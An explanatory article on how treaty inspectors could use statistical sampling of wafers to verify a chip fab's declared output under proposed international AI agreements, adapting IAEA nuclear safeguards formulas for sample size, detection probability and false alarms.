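# Statistical sampling of lots, wafers and dies to verify what a chip fab produced

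## What inspectors would sample in a chip fab, and why

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Several proposed international agreements on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would open fabs to inspection, because only a few fabs make the specialised chips that train and run large AI models. A fab's operator would report what the plant made and how much of it, and inspectors would have to check that this declaration is true. They could not test everything, because a large fab can finish thousands of wafers a day and the most thorough tests destroy what they examine. Statistical sampling would let them test a few items picked at random and draw a conclusion of known reliability about the rest. Nuclear inspectors and factory quality departments have used sampling for decades, and most of the mathematics a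 fab inspector would need comes from their work.

### From blank silicon to a finished chip

A fab makes many copies of a chip at once on a wafer, a silicon disc that is 300 millimetres across in a modern plant. Each copy is called a die. Wafers travel from machine to machine in lots, usually of 25, in a sealed carrier on an overhead track. Every lot and wafer has a number, and the plant's computers log each machine that a lot visits.

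A fab builds chips layer by layer. For each layer, machines deposit a film of material, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, print a pattern with light, etch the film where the pattern has left it bare, and then clean and measure the wafer. A leading-edge chip has dozens of layers, so a wafer passes through many hundreds of steps over about three months. The printing step is called lithography, and very few companies can build the machines for it. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), the Dutch company ASML ships every machine that prints with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and 90 percent of the immersion machines one generation older.

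The pattern for each layer sits on a mask, a plate that works like a photographic negative. A machine projects the mask onto one small field of the wafer, shifts the wafer and projects again until the pattern covers the disc. The dies on a wafer are therefore normally copies of one another, so inspectors can identify the whole wafer from one die. A lot normally holds one product as well, but nothing physical enforces this. An operator could hide two wafers of another product among 23 of the declared one.

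Wafers start the route blank, so one meant for phone processors looks the same as one meant for AI chips, and only a database entry distinguishes them. The first printed layer fixes the size and spacing of the dies, which inspectors can check. A large AI accelerator (a chip for the arithmetic that AI models need) might yield 40 good dies per wafer, and a phone processor several hundred. Die size is weak evidence on its own, because server processors are also large and designers can split an accelerator into smaller pieces. The circuit layout is better evidence, but it builds up gradually, and two products can share their lower layers and differ only in the wiring above. A wafer that inspectors pull in its third week may therefore be harder to identify than one they pull in its tenth.

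*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI chips are easy to tell from other products of the same process. It cites their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and their specialised blocks for multiplying matrices. This is right for a finished accelerator, but the memory consists of separate chips that are joined to the processor only during packaging. On a wafer, an inspector could look only for the matrix blocks and the circuits that connect to the memory. Scher and colleagues also concede that a chip's outward characteristics reveal little about its function.

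### Two ways to hide production

A hypothetical fab, described here in round numbers, starts 100,000 wafers a month in 4,000 lots, or 1,200,000 wafers in 48,000 lots a year. Each wafer takes three months to process, so about 300,000 are on the floor at any moment. The operator wants to hide 10,000 accelerators a year. At 40 good dies per wafer, that takes 250 wafers, or ten full lots. This is one in every 4,800 wafers the fab starts. The smallest hidden output a treaty should aim to catch is a policy choice, like the one the International Atomic Energy Agency made when it set goal quantities for nuclear material.

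The operator could run the 250 wafers under the name of a permitted product, perhaps a phone processor. Each would then be a false wafer, meaning a wafer on the declared list whose true content differs from the declaration. Alternatively, the operator could leave the wafers out of the declaration. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives two examples of rules that fab inspections might verify. Mislabelling would break one, that a fab may make only authorised designs, and undeclared output would break the other, a limit on the number of chips.

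Sampling from the list can detect only mislabelling. Inspectors could test all 1,200,000 listed wafers, find every entry accurate, and still miss 250 wafers that the list omits. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketched other checks for a declared fab that under-reports its output: instruments on the chip-making machines to monitor production, scrutiny of the plant's material purchases, and permanent monitoring of everything that leaves through its gates. Inspectors would also have to know every route by which wafers can leave. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that an overhead track links two fabs of the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, so wafers can pass between them within what is in effect one cleanroom.

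Inspectors need both counting and sampling, because an operator who can hide wafers from a weak count has no need to mislabel them. Once the count is strong, mislabelling becomes the easier offence, and inspectors have to catch it by sampling.

A real fab has already filled orders placed under false descriptions. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reached the Chinese company Huawei in a case where firms used shell companies and intermediary designers to evade export restrictions. SemiAnalysis puts the quantity at thousands of leading-edge wafers, many times the 250 wafers in the example, but calls it low compared with what Huawei obtained from SMIC. The customers deceived the fab in that case, while a treaty inspector must allow for the fab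 itself being deceptive. But even an honest fab can repeat a false product description, and comparing the wafer with the fab's own records would not expose it. Inspectors would need independent knowledge of what the declared product looks like.

### What the treaty proposals ask of fabs

Fabs appeal to treaty drafters because only a few of them matter for AI chips. Scher and colleagues note that most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants run. *The Closing Window* (2026) advises governments to keep the supply chain concentrated so that a future agreement will have fewer facilities to monitor.

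Proposals describe only briefly what inspectors would do inside a fab. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists fab inspections among ten verification methods. Under its proposal, inspectors would determine how many chips a plant makes and of what kind. They could estimate its maximum possible output from the floor area or the number of lithography machines. They could also check a sample of chips, perhaps midway through production, for whatever control mechanisms the agreement requires. The estimated maximum is a useful check on a plant's overall claims and might reveal a hidden production line, but it would not reveal ten hidden lots. Those 250 wafers are about 0.02 percent of the illustrative fab's yearly output, and no estimate from floor area comes near that precision.

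In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart added inventory audits, cameras, employee interviews and tests of fabricated chips. Baker had already combined several such measures, but he offered his scheme to show that nuclear methods could be adapted, and explicitly not as a policy recommendation.

Under Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an international technical body would coordinate monitoring from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly. Where tracking proved infeasible, production of AI chips would have to stop. The treaty's governing council could also cap annual output. But the draft leaves the definitions of an AI chip and a production facility, along with the monitoring methods, to an annex that does not yet exist. As a precedent, the commentary cites the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces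 Treaty, which allowed inspectors to weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a relevant missile as they left former missile plants. Fab inspectors would have a harder task than this precedent suggests, because a carrier of 25 wafers fits in the boot of a car.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found fab inspections in only three: those of Wasil and colleagues, of Scher and Thiergart, and of Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Six proposals, including the Article VI draft, call for tracking chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a regime of chip tracking, transfer controls and fab controls technically sufficient to keep new chips under supervision, but they leave the details of implementation to future work. A large gap in those details is that tracking covers only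 chips already recognised as AI chips. If an operator declares a wafer of AI chips as phone processors, it never enters the tracking system, and inspectors have to test wafers of permitted products to find it.

None of these proposals gives the number of wafers to sample at a fab. Baker comes closest, with a calculation for finished chips. He assumed a stock of 2.5 billion chips, a deliberately very high figure, and a serious violation that takes between 10,000 and 100,000 of them running for a year. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting the violation, inspectors would have to examine 580,000 chips a year if it used 10,000 chips and 58,000 if it used 100,000. His formula is a variant of one that Yonadav Shavit proposed for sampling chips in data centres. The result does not apply to wafers, because a thorough test uses up the wafer, whereas inspectors can check many finished chips by their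 identifiers and for signs of tampering, then return them to use. Baker's cost estimate also assumes that inspectors can verify a fab's output without interrupting production, and he warned that the costs could be much higher if they cannot.

US export rules already allow sampling. According to the law firm Pillsbury, one rule requires a qualified American laboratory to test advanced chips before they may go to China, but lets it test a representative sample from a batch instead of every chip. That suits an exporter whose chips are all supposed to be alike, but an inspector looking for one wafer in 4,800 would almost certainly miss it by testing a handful of typical wafers.

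### Detection and false alarms in a box of 100

Suppose a box holds 100 items, 5 of them false, and an inspector draws 10 at random without putting any back. The 100 items are the population. To draw fairly, the inspector needs a complete list of them, called the sampling list. The 10 items drawn are the sample, and the sampling fraction is 10 divided by 100, or 10 percent.

The detection probability is the chance that at least one of the 5 false items turns up among the 10. It is easier to work out the chance that none does. The first draw misses with probability 95/100. If it misses, 94 true items remain among 99, so the second draw misses with probability 94/99, and so on down to the tenth:

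95/100 × 94/99 × … × 86/91 ≈ 0.58

The inspector therefore has a 42 percent chance of catching the cheat. Drawing ten clean items is weak evidence that the box has no false ones, because a box with five false items gives that result more often than not. Drawing 20 items raises the chance of detection to 68 percent, which is less than double because the second ten sometimes include false items when the first ten have already exposed the cheat.

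The arithmetic so far assumes that the inspector can recognise a false item on sight, which is harder with chips. Harack and colleagues report that no known non-destructive technique can image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading-edge chip, spread over dozens of layers. A laboratory could in theory image one layer, strip it off and image the next, but that would destroy the chip and would not prove that a neighbouring chip is identical. Trade secrets add a political obstacle, because chip designers and fabs would resist showing inspectors enough to make the comparison. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues surveyed the techniques for checking chips during design and manufacture in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026) and found that no single technique gives sufficient protection.

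Much of this difficulty concerns hidden alterations to an otherwise correct chip. Telling an accelerator from a phone processor requires less detailed inspection, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that independent teardown could reveal various performance characteristics of a fabricated chip. Harack and colleagues write that random inspection can constrain a cheat who has to alter many pieces of hardware, but offers no protection where a single altered piece is enough. Hiding 10,000 accelerators would take many wafers, so sampling has a chance of detecting it.

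For sampling calculations, all that matters about the laboratory test is how often it errs. If the test recognises a false item nine times in ten, the detection probability for the box with ten draws falls from 42 to 38 percent. The test can also wrongly flag true items, which harms honest operators. If it flags one true item in a hundred, an inspector who draws ten items from an entirely honest box has an almost 10 percent chance of flagging at least one. This false alarm probability grows with the sample and reaches 63 percent with a hundred tests. An inspectorate that tested thousands of wafers a year with that error rate would often raise false alarms unless it confirmed each suspicious result with a further test before accusing anyone.

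## Deciding how much hidden output the plan must catch

Suppose inspectors at the illustrative fab test 12,000 wafers a year, one in every hundred. If the operator has slipped in 250 false wafers, the inspectors have about a 92 percent chance of drawing at least one. If there are only 25, the chance falls to 22 percent. Whether 12,000 tests are enough therefore depends on how much hidden output matters and how sure inspectors need to be. It also depends on how soon they need to know, because a 92 percent chance of discovery is much less useful if the laboratory reports a year after the chips went into use. These questions can't be answered with statistics, so the parties to a treaty have to fix the amount, the probability and the deadline before anyone can calculate the sample size.

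### How the IAEA chose its numbers

Nuclear inspectors had to make the same choices. Their 1972 standard agreement commits them to "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material (quoted in *Timely Detection Under the State-level Concept*, Larrimore, 2012). The agreement did not define "timely" or "significant". *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) referred the problem to a group of technical advisers, who in 1977 proposed a significant quantity, a detection time, a detection probability and a false alarm probability. They offered these as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

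The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. The figures allow for unavoidable losses in manufacturing.

The deadline comes from the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon if it had already built and tested everything else. The IAEA's estimates range from 7–10 days for plutonium metal to 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA listed fixed detection goals of one month, three months or one year, depending on the material. It now sets performance targets for each state, such as the required probability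 of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given period.

The IAEA commonly plans for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 percent, which it calls low, medium and high. It generally keeps the false alarm probability small, and gives 1 percent as an example.

Critics have disputed these numbers for decades. Cochran argued that the significant quantities for weapon-usable material were about eight times too large. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had estimated that a skilled designer could build a one-kiloton weapon with 1 kilogram of plutonium, while an unskilled one would need 6 kilograms for a 20-kiloton weapon. Cochran also found it puzzling that the agency allowed itself a month to detect the loss of metal that a state could turn into weapon parts in ten days. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989)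 described a wide split over whether to put extra effort into speed or sensitivity. The agency did not always meet its own goals. FDD (2017), a Washington research institute, reports that in 2000 it fully met the quantity goal at 88 percent of 276 facilities holding weapon-usable material, and the timeliness goal at 85 percent.

Cochran's objection about skill applies more strongly to computing. A more skilled designer can build a bomb with less plutonium, but physics sets a minimum. Nobody knows of a comparable minimum for the number of chips needed to train a dangerous AI model.

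### What could serve as a significant quantity of chips

The simplest way to set the goal is as a number of accelerators, which inspectors can convert directly into wafers. But chips improve, so 10,000 of a later model may have as much computing power as 20,000 of an earlier one. Total computing power is a steadier measure, usually given in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an accelerator that Nvidia announced in 2022. To use this measure, inspectors would need a performance figure for every new design, including designs they know about only from the operator.

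The plan could also start from a treaty's limit on training, but the proposed limits vary widely. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in four proposals. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations, while two other proposals set the limit at 10^27. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. If real training achieves 40 percent of that, one chip performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations in a year. About 80 hidden H100s could then exceed the stricter limit within a year, and exceeding the looser one would take about 80,000. At 40 good dies per wafer, that is 2 wafers for the stricter limit and 2,000 for the looser one.

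The third approach is to ask what the other verification methods would miss. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and may fail below that. Large sites need cooling towers or big chiller plants, which look out of place on a small building. A site a tenth of the size has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. If satellites can find large clusters of hidden chips, fab inspectors should concentrate on catching the production of chips for smaller clusters.

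This is the best argument for a goal of 10,000 accelerators, and it has some independent support. One proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's list would prohibit computing clusters faster than 10^19 operations a second, which is also about the speed of 10,000 H100s. But the evidence for the satellite limit is thin. It comes from one open-source study, whose software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. The study therefore doesn't show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts detection begins to fail.

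### The case for a lower or a higher goal

An operator who hides 10,000 accelerators a year will have 30,000 after three years, and can spread them over several buildings that are each too small to attract attention. A single large concealed site may also escape notice, since Koopmanschap and Barten say that hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out. They also expect better algorithms to reduce the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities, so a treaty would have to lower its thresholds over time. These points all favour a goal below 10,000.

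But 10,000 accelerators are a very small part of the world's supply. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) puts yearly output at very roughly 5 million Nvidia Blackwell chips or their equivalent, so 10,000 would be 0.2 percent of a year's output. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites public reports that Microsoft alone owned between 475,000 and 855,000 H100s at the end of 2024. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for even after a thorough search of ownership records. A state that had already hidden 100,000 of those missing chips would gain little by risking exposure for another 10,000.

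That last argument is sound when a treaty begins, but it weakens each year because the missing chips age and fail, and a state that wanted to keep up would need new ones from a fab. The number of wafers inspectors would have to test is a better reason not to set the goal very low. Halving the goal quantity roughly doubles that number. At the stricter training limit, where two wafers would be enough for a violation, inspectors would have to destroy more than two-thirds of the fab's output to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Sampling cannot enforce a limit that strict, so the parties would have to rely on continuous tracking or on stopping production.

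A goal of 10,000 hidden accelerators is a reasonable compromise between these pressures, though it does not mean that 9,000 would be safe. Inspectors may still catch smaller numbers, since a plan with a 90 percent chance of catching 10,000 has a 68 percent chance of catching 5,000.

The goal should also cover all of a state's fabs together. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues) examines a cheat who assembles one significant quantity from several groups of items that inspectors sample separately. In the paper's hypothetical enrichment plant, the cheat did best by taking a fifth from the depleted uranium and the rest from the enriched uranium, which left inspectors an 11 percent chance of detection. A state with five fabs could similarly hide 2,000 accelerators at each. If each fab's plan were designed to catch 10,000 with 90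 percent probability, inspectors would have only a 37 percent chance of detecting the 2,000 hidden at any one fab. They would still have a 90 percent chance of detecting the cheating at one or more of the five, if they sample every fab at the same rate and treat a false wafer at any of them as a violation by the state.

### From accelerators to wafers

Inspectors sample wafers, so they have to convert the goal into a number of wafers, starting with the area of the die. TechPowerUp, a hardware database, lists the H100's die at 814 square millimetres, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

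The second step is the number of candidate dies, meaning all the complete dies that fit on a wafer, whether or not they work. A common approximation for a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A is

candidates ≈ πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim. For a 300-millimetre wafer and an 814-square-millimetre die, the result is 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63. Excluding an unusable 3-millimetre margin at the edge reduces it to 60. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) puts 72 H100 dies on a wafer, which would leave only 17 percent of the disc unused. A forum post, *Random Blackwell thoughts*, gives about 60 for a die of similar size. The estimate of 63 is reasonable, and the uncertainty about yield matters more.

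Yield is the share of candidates that work. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) uses the standard calculation, which multiplies the number of candidates by yield and rounds down. For the illustrative fab, 40 good dies out of 63 imply a yield of about 63 percent. That is within the typical range for advanced processes, which the research group Epoch AI puts at 50 to 85 percent in the *Methodology* for its dataset on chip components. These are outsiders' estimates, because fabs keep their yields secret.

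A rough calculation from defect rates suggests that 40 good H100 dies per wafer is plausible. The Cerebras comparison assumes one defect per 1,000 square millimetres, or about 0.8 per H100 die. If defects fall at random, 44 percent of dies have none, or 28 of the 63 on a wafer. A chipmaker can also sell many dies that have a few bad processor blocks, because the H100 design has 144 blocks and the main version ships with 132 of them working, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator*.

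The last step is to convert accelerators to dies. Each H100 has one die, so 10,000 accelerators need 10,000 good dies. At 40 good dies per wafer, that takes 250 wafers, or ten full lots. This ignores losses in packaging, where a failed assembly also ruins the die. Epoch AI puts mature packaging yields at 95 to 99 percent, which would raise the figure to between 253 and 264 wafers.

Current accelerators often have two large dies. Nvidia's Blackwell generation had largely replaced the H100's generation in production by the end of 2025. Blackwell joins two dies that are each close to the printing limit, according to a magazine article carried by Readly (2024). With 40 good dies per wafer, each wafer supplies 20 accelerators, so 10,000 accelerators take 500 wafers. The cheat has to hide twice as many wafers as for 10,000 H100s and is easier to catch. But if each accelerator does the work of two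 H100s, the cheat needs only 5,000 of them for the same computing power, which take 250 wafers.

| Case | Good dies per wafer | Accelerators | Wafers needed | Full lots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One die, illustrative yield | 40 | 10,000 | 250 | 10 |
| One die, 50 percent yield | 31 | 10,000 | 323 | 13 |
| One die, 85 percent yield | 53 | 10,000 | 189 | 8 |
| Two dies, goal set as a number of chips | 40 | 10,000 | 500 | 20 |
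| Two dies, goal set as computing power | 40 | 5,000 | 250 | 10 |

With a high yield, a cheat needs fewer false wafers, which makes them harder to find, so inspectors who are unsure of the yield should assume a high one. They should also expect a secret programme to accept damaged dies that a paying customer would reject. Even if the programme could use all 63 candidate dies on each wafer, it would need 159 wafers.

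### The illustrative fab

With 1,200,000 wafer starts a year, the illustrative fab is large but plausible. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC completed 576,000 wafers on its five-nanometre family of processes in the last quarter of 2025, and the illustrative fab would produce about half as many per quarter. Epoch AI also estimates that the four leading American designers of AI accelerators used only about 10 percent of TSMC's advanced capacity that year. An operator could hide a false wafer among the many legitimate phone and computer processors.

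### How soon, and how sure

For chips, the conversion time is the time between a finished wafer and a shipped accelerator. Epoch AI assumes this takes about 10 weeks, with a range of 8 to 14, for testing, cutting, packaging and delivery. If inspectors take a wafer as it leaves the line and the laboratory identifies it within eight weeks, they can usually still intercept the rest of the lot during packaging. After that they have to search for finished chips, which is much harder. Late discovery still helps, because training a large model takes time and a hidden cluster remains useful to its owner for years.

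The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts over time. A fab operator could likewise run all ten false lots in one week or one lot every five weeks. Reaching a conclusion once a year would be adequate for the slow pattern, but chips made in a single week in January could run for months before inspectors reached it. Inspectors therefore need to draw and test wafers throughout the year.

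A simple model of deterrence gives some guidance on the detection probability. A rational operator stays honest if the expected penalty outweighs the expected gain. With a 90 percent chance of detection, this holds if the gain from cheating is less than nine times the penalty for being caught. At 50 percent the gain must be smaller than the penalty, and at 20 percent smaller than a quarter of it. The IAEA considers deterrence essentially impossible to quantify, and governments cannot reliably estimate the value of a secret lead in AI. The model still shows why a low detection probability is adequate only where penalties are severe and certain.

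If inspectors miss a violation, they harm the other parties to the treaty, which have limited their own production in the belief that everyone else has done the same. A false alarm first harms the operator, which may have to stop machines, delay customers and open its designs to further examination. The host state also faces an accusation it cannot easily disprove. Repeated false alarms would harm the other parties too, since governments would learn to ignore the inspectors.

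To keep the chance of a false alarm at 1 percent a year over 12,000 tests, inspectors could wrongly condemn no more than about one true wafer in 1.2 million. No single laboratory test is likely to be that reliable, but two independent tests together could be if each wrongly failed about one true wafer in 1,100.

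## Calculating the sample when each wafer passes or fails

With the goal set at 250 false wafers on a yearly list of 1,200,000, inspectors can calculate how many wafers to test. The arithmetic is simplest when the laboratory reports only whether each wafer carries the declared product. Statisticians call this attributes sampling. Small falsifications of measured quantities need a different method. For now, we assume that the laboratory is always right and that inspectors draw individual wafers from the complete list, each with an equal chance and none twice.

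A single false wafer in the sample fails the inspection. The IAEA (1982) chose this kind of zero-acceptance plan in its statistics manual for inspectors because it keeps the sample as small as possible. If inspectors accepted one or two false items, they would need a larger sample to have the same chance of catching a cheat. The manual does not set a fixed response to finding a false item. Inspectors might check every item in the group or let the operator correct its records before another visit, but most likely they would estimate how much the error affects the plant's accounts.

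### The chance of drawing no false wafer

Let N be the number of wafers on the list, d the number of false ones, and n the number that inspectors draw. Mathematicians write C(N, n) for the number of ways to choose n things from N. A sample with no false wafers consists of n of the N − d true ones, so the chance of missing every false wafer is

P(miss) = C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

This is one value of the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of false wafers in the sample. *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited* (2024) illustrates it with a vendor who has 10 customers, 7 of them satisfied, and questions 5. The vendor can choose the five in 252 ways, and 21 of those include only satisfied customers. The chance of hearing no complaint is therefore 21/252, or about 8 percent.

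For a fab, C(N, n) has more than 30,000 digits, but there is an easier way to do the sum. Instead of following the n draws, follow the d false wafers. The first one escapes if it is among the N − n wafers that inspectors leave alone, which has probability (N − n)/N. If it does escape, N − n − 1 of the other N − 1 wafers are also left alone, so the second escapes with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on:

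P(miss) = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − d + 1)/(N − d + 1)

For 10 draws from a box of 100 items, 5 of them false, this method multiplies five factors instead of the earlier ten. The product 90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96 is again 0.58.

Each factor is slightly smaller than the one before it. Using the first factor d times therefore gives a result that is a little too high, but much simpler:

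P(miss) ≈ (1 − n/N)^d

For the box this is 0.9^5, or 0.59. The sampling fraction is n/N. When it is 10 percent, each false item has a 90 percent chance of being left out of the sample, and the cheat succeeds only if all of them are left out. *vVote* (2014), a paper on a verifiable voting system, uses the same steps to calculate how many ballots to check for fraud.

### The IAEA formula and its accuracy

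Write β for the chance of a miss that the parties are willing to accept. Setting (1 − n/N)^d equal to β and solving for n gives the formula in the IAEA manual:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

The manual's first example is a plant that makes low-enriched uranium fuel and has 12,000 items of feed material, averaging 20 kilograms of uranium each. The goal is to detect the loss of 1,500 kilograms with 95 percent probability, so β is 0.05. The manual assumes that a cheat would empty each item it falsifies completely, in order to falsify as few as possible. That takes 1,500/20, or 75 items. The 75th root of 0.05 is 0.96084, so n is 12,000 × 0.03916 = 469.9. The result is always rounded up, so inspectors test 470 items.

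The formula slightly overstates the chance of a miss, so it never gives too small a sample. The manual also includes a closer approximation, n ≈ ½(1 − β^(1/d))(2N − d + 1). In this example, it gives 469, the same as the exact calculation.

Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, compared the IAEA formula with the exact one. In every case relevant to safeguards, the exact sample was the same size or up to three items smaller. Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, give an example with 2,500 fuel assemblies, 14 of them false. For a 90 percent detection probability, the formula gives 380 measurements, but 379 are enough. Krieger and Burr consider the exact method appealing where samples are expensive. Wafers are expensive, but saving three in a sample of thousands does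 not justify a dispute between the parties.

The approximation is much worse when false items make up a large part of a short list. If inspectors draw 5 items from 10, and 5 of the 10 are false, the approximate chance of a miss is 3.1 percent and the true chance is 0.4 percent. The manual warns against using the simple formula to evaluate a plan in such cases because it understates the inspectors' effectiveness.

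Wendelberger (2022), in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, found that approximations used in nuclear audits can also give too small a sample. One cause is a fractional number of false items. If 3 percent of 78 items are false, that is 2.34 items, which is impossible, but software that accepts the fraction gives a sample of 56. Wendelberger averaged over lists with two false items and lists with three, weighted so that the mean is 2.34, and found that inspectors need a sample of 58. Fab inspectors can avoid the problem by rounding the number of false wafers down, which makes the sample larger.

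A fab's list of wafers for the year is complete only in December. Rather than wait for it, inspectors could decide separately about each wafer as it leaves the line, selecting it with a fixed probability p. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) compares this with drawing a fixed number from a finished list. With independent selection, the chance of missing all d bad items is exactly (1 − p)^d, so the IAEA's approximation becomes exact. The two methods can differ a good deal when bad items are common. If half of 100 items are bad and the rate is 1 percent, a fixed draw of one item finds a bad one with 50 percent probability and independent selection with 39.5 percent. With 250 false wafers among 1,200,000, there is practically no difference.

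### The sample for the illustrative fab

For the illustrative fab, N is 1,200,000 and d is 250. At 95 percent detection probability the formula gives 14,294 wafers a year, or about 39 a day. The sampling fraction is 1.19 percent. Other detection probabilities need these samples:

| Detection probability | Wafers tested a year | Sampling fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1,071 | 0.09 percent |
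| 50 percent | 3,323 | 0.28 percent |
| 90 percent | 11,002 | 0.92 percent |
| 95 percent | 14,294 | 1.19 percent |
| 99 percent | 21,903 | 1.83 percent |

Each further step towards certainty takes more wafers than the one before. Going from 90 to 95 percent adds about 3,300 wafers to the sample, and going from 95 to 99 percent adds another 7,600.

A simple rule gives nearly the same answers. The number β^(1/d) can also be written as e^(ln β/d), and for a small x, 1 − e^(−x) is almost equal to x. The sampling fraction is therefore about −ln β divided by d. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.00, so at 95 percent

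n/N ≈ 3/d

With 250 false wafers this gives 1.2 percent. At 90 percent detection probability the 3 becomes 2.3.

The size of the list does not appear on the right-hand side, so the fraction that inspectors must test depends only on the number of hidden wafers. A fab twice as large therefore needs twice as many tests to meet the same goal.

For this reason, a treaty should not simply require inspectors to test some round percentage of output. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* calculates that an audit of 10 percent of items has a more than 99 percent chance of finding at least one bad item if there are fifty, but only a 10 percent chance if there is one. In the IAEA manual's second example, a store holds 360 containers of mixed-oxide powder with an average of 0.375 kilograms of plutonium each, and inspectors aim to detect the loss of 8 kilograms, or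 just over 21 containers. They have to test 48 containers, which is 13 percent of the store. If they tested only 4 percent, the rate that suits the 12,000 uranium items, they would test 15 containers and have only about a 60 percent chance of detecting the loss.

The same pattern appears in Yonadav Shavit's scheme for inspecting AI chips in data centres, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). To have a 90 percent chance of catching a prohibited training run that occupied 314 H100s for a year, inspectors would check 771 chips a year from a stock of 100,000, or 77,200 from a stock of 10 million. In both cases they would check 0.77 percent of the stock. A run that needed about 4,000 H100s would require only 60 checks a year from the stock of 100,000.

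A fixed number of tests can be an even worse rule than a fixed percentage. Under US Department of Energy rules, inspectors of the most sensitive nuclear material must be able to detect, with 95 percent confidence, that 3 percent of items are defective. Wendelberger calculated that this takes a sample of 99 items whether the list has 15,000 items or 10 million. The sample stays the same because the number of defective items grows with the list. But 3 percent of the illustrative fab's output is 36,000 wafers, enough for 1.44 million accelerators. A sample of 99 wafers would have a 2 percent chance of including any of the 250 that matter. Treaty drafters who borrow a standard from another field should therefore check whether it is designed to detect a share of the items or an absolute amount.

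### Wafers with more good dies than average

The IAEA formula divides the goal by the average content of an item, so it assumes all items have equal content. *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (Jaech and Donoho, 1989) notes that this assumption is generally wrong to some extent, and derives larger or smaller samples to correct for it. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) models a cheat who empties as few items as possible. When contents vary, nobody can know that number exactly in advance, so the paper calculates the expected sample size and the expected chance of detection.

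On a wafer, the content is the number of good dies. An operator cannot know a wafer's yield before processing it, but it can run the secret lots on its best machines with its best staff. At 53 good dies per wafer, as in the earlier high-yield case, it needs only 189 wafers for its secret production. A sample of 14,294 wafers would then catch the operator with 90 percent probability, and inspectors would need 18,871 to get back to 95 percent. That shortfall of 4,577 wafers is much larger than the one or two wafers that depend on the choice of formula, so inspectors should focus on finding out the best yield the fab can achieve.

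### When the test misses some false wafers

Laboratories make mistakes, especially with unfinished wafers. Let q be the probability that the test recognises a false wafer when it gets one. A false wafer now has two ways to escape. Inspectors may not draw it, or they may draw it and fail to recognise it. Its chance of being caught is q × n/N, so

P(miss) ≈ (1 − q × n/N)^d

and the sample has to grow by a factor of 1/q:

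n ≈ (N/q)(1 − β^(1/d))

At q = 0.8, the illustrative fab's sample rises from 14,294 to 17,868 wafers. A value of 0.8 is not unusual for field inspection. IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), the international standard for inspecting plant shipments for pests, uses it as an example and advises against assuming 100 percent detection, because some infected plants have no symptoms and inspectors overlook things.

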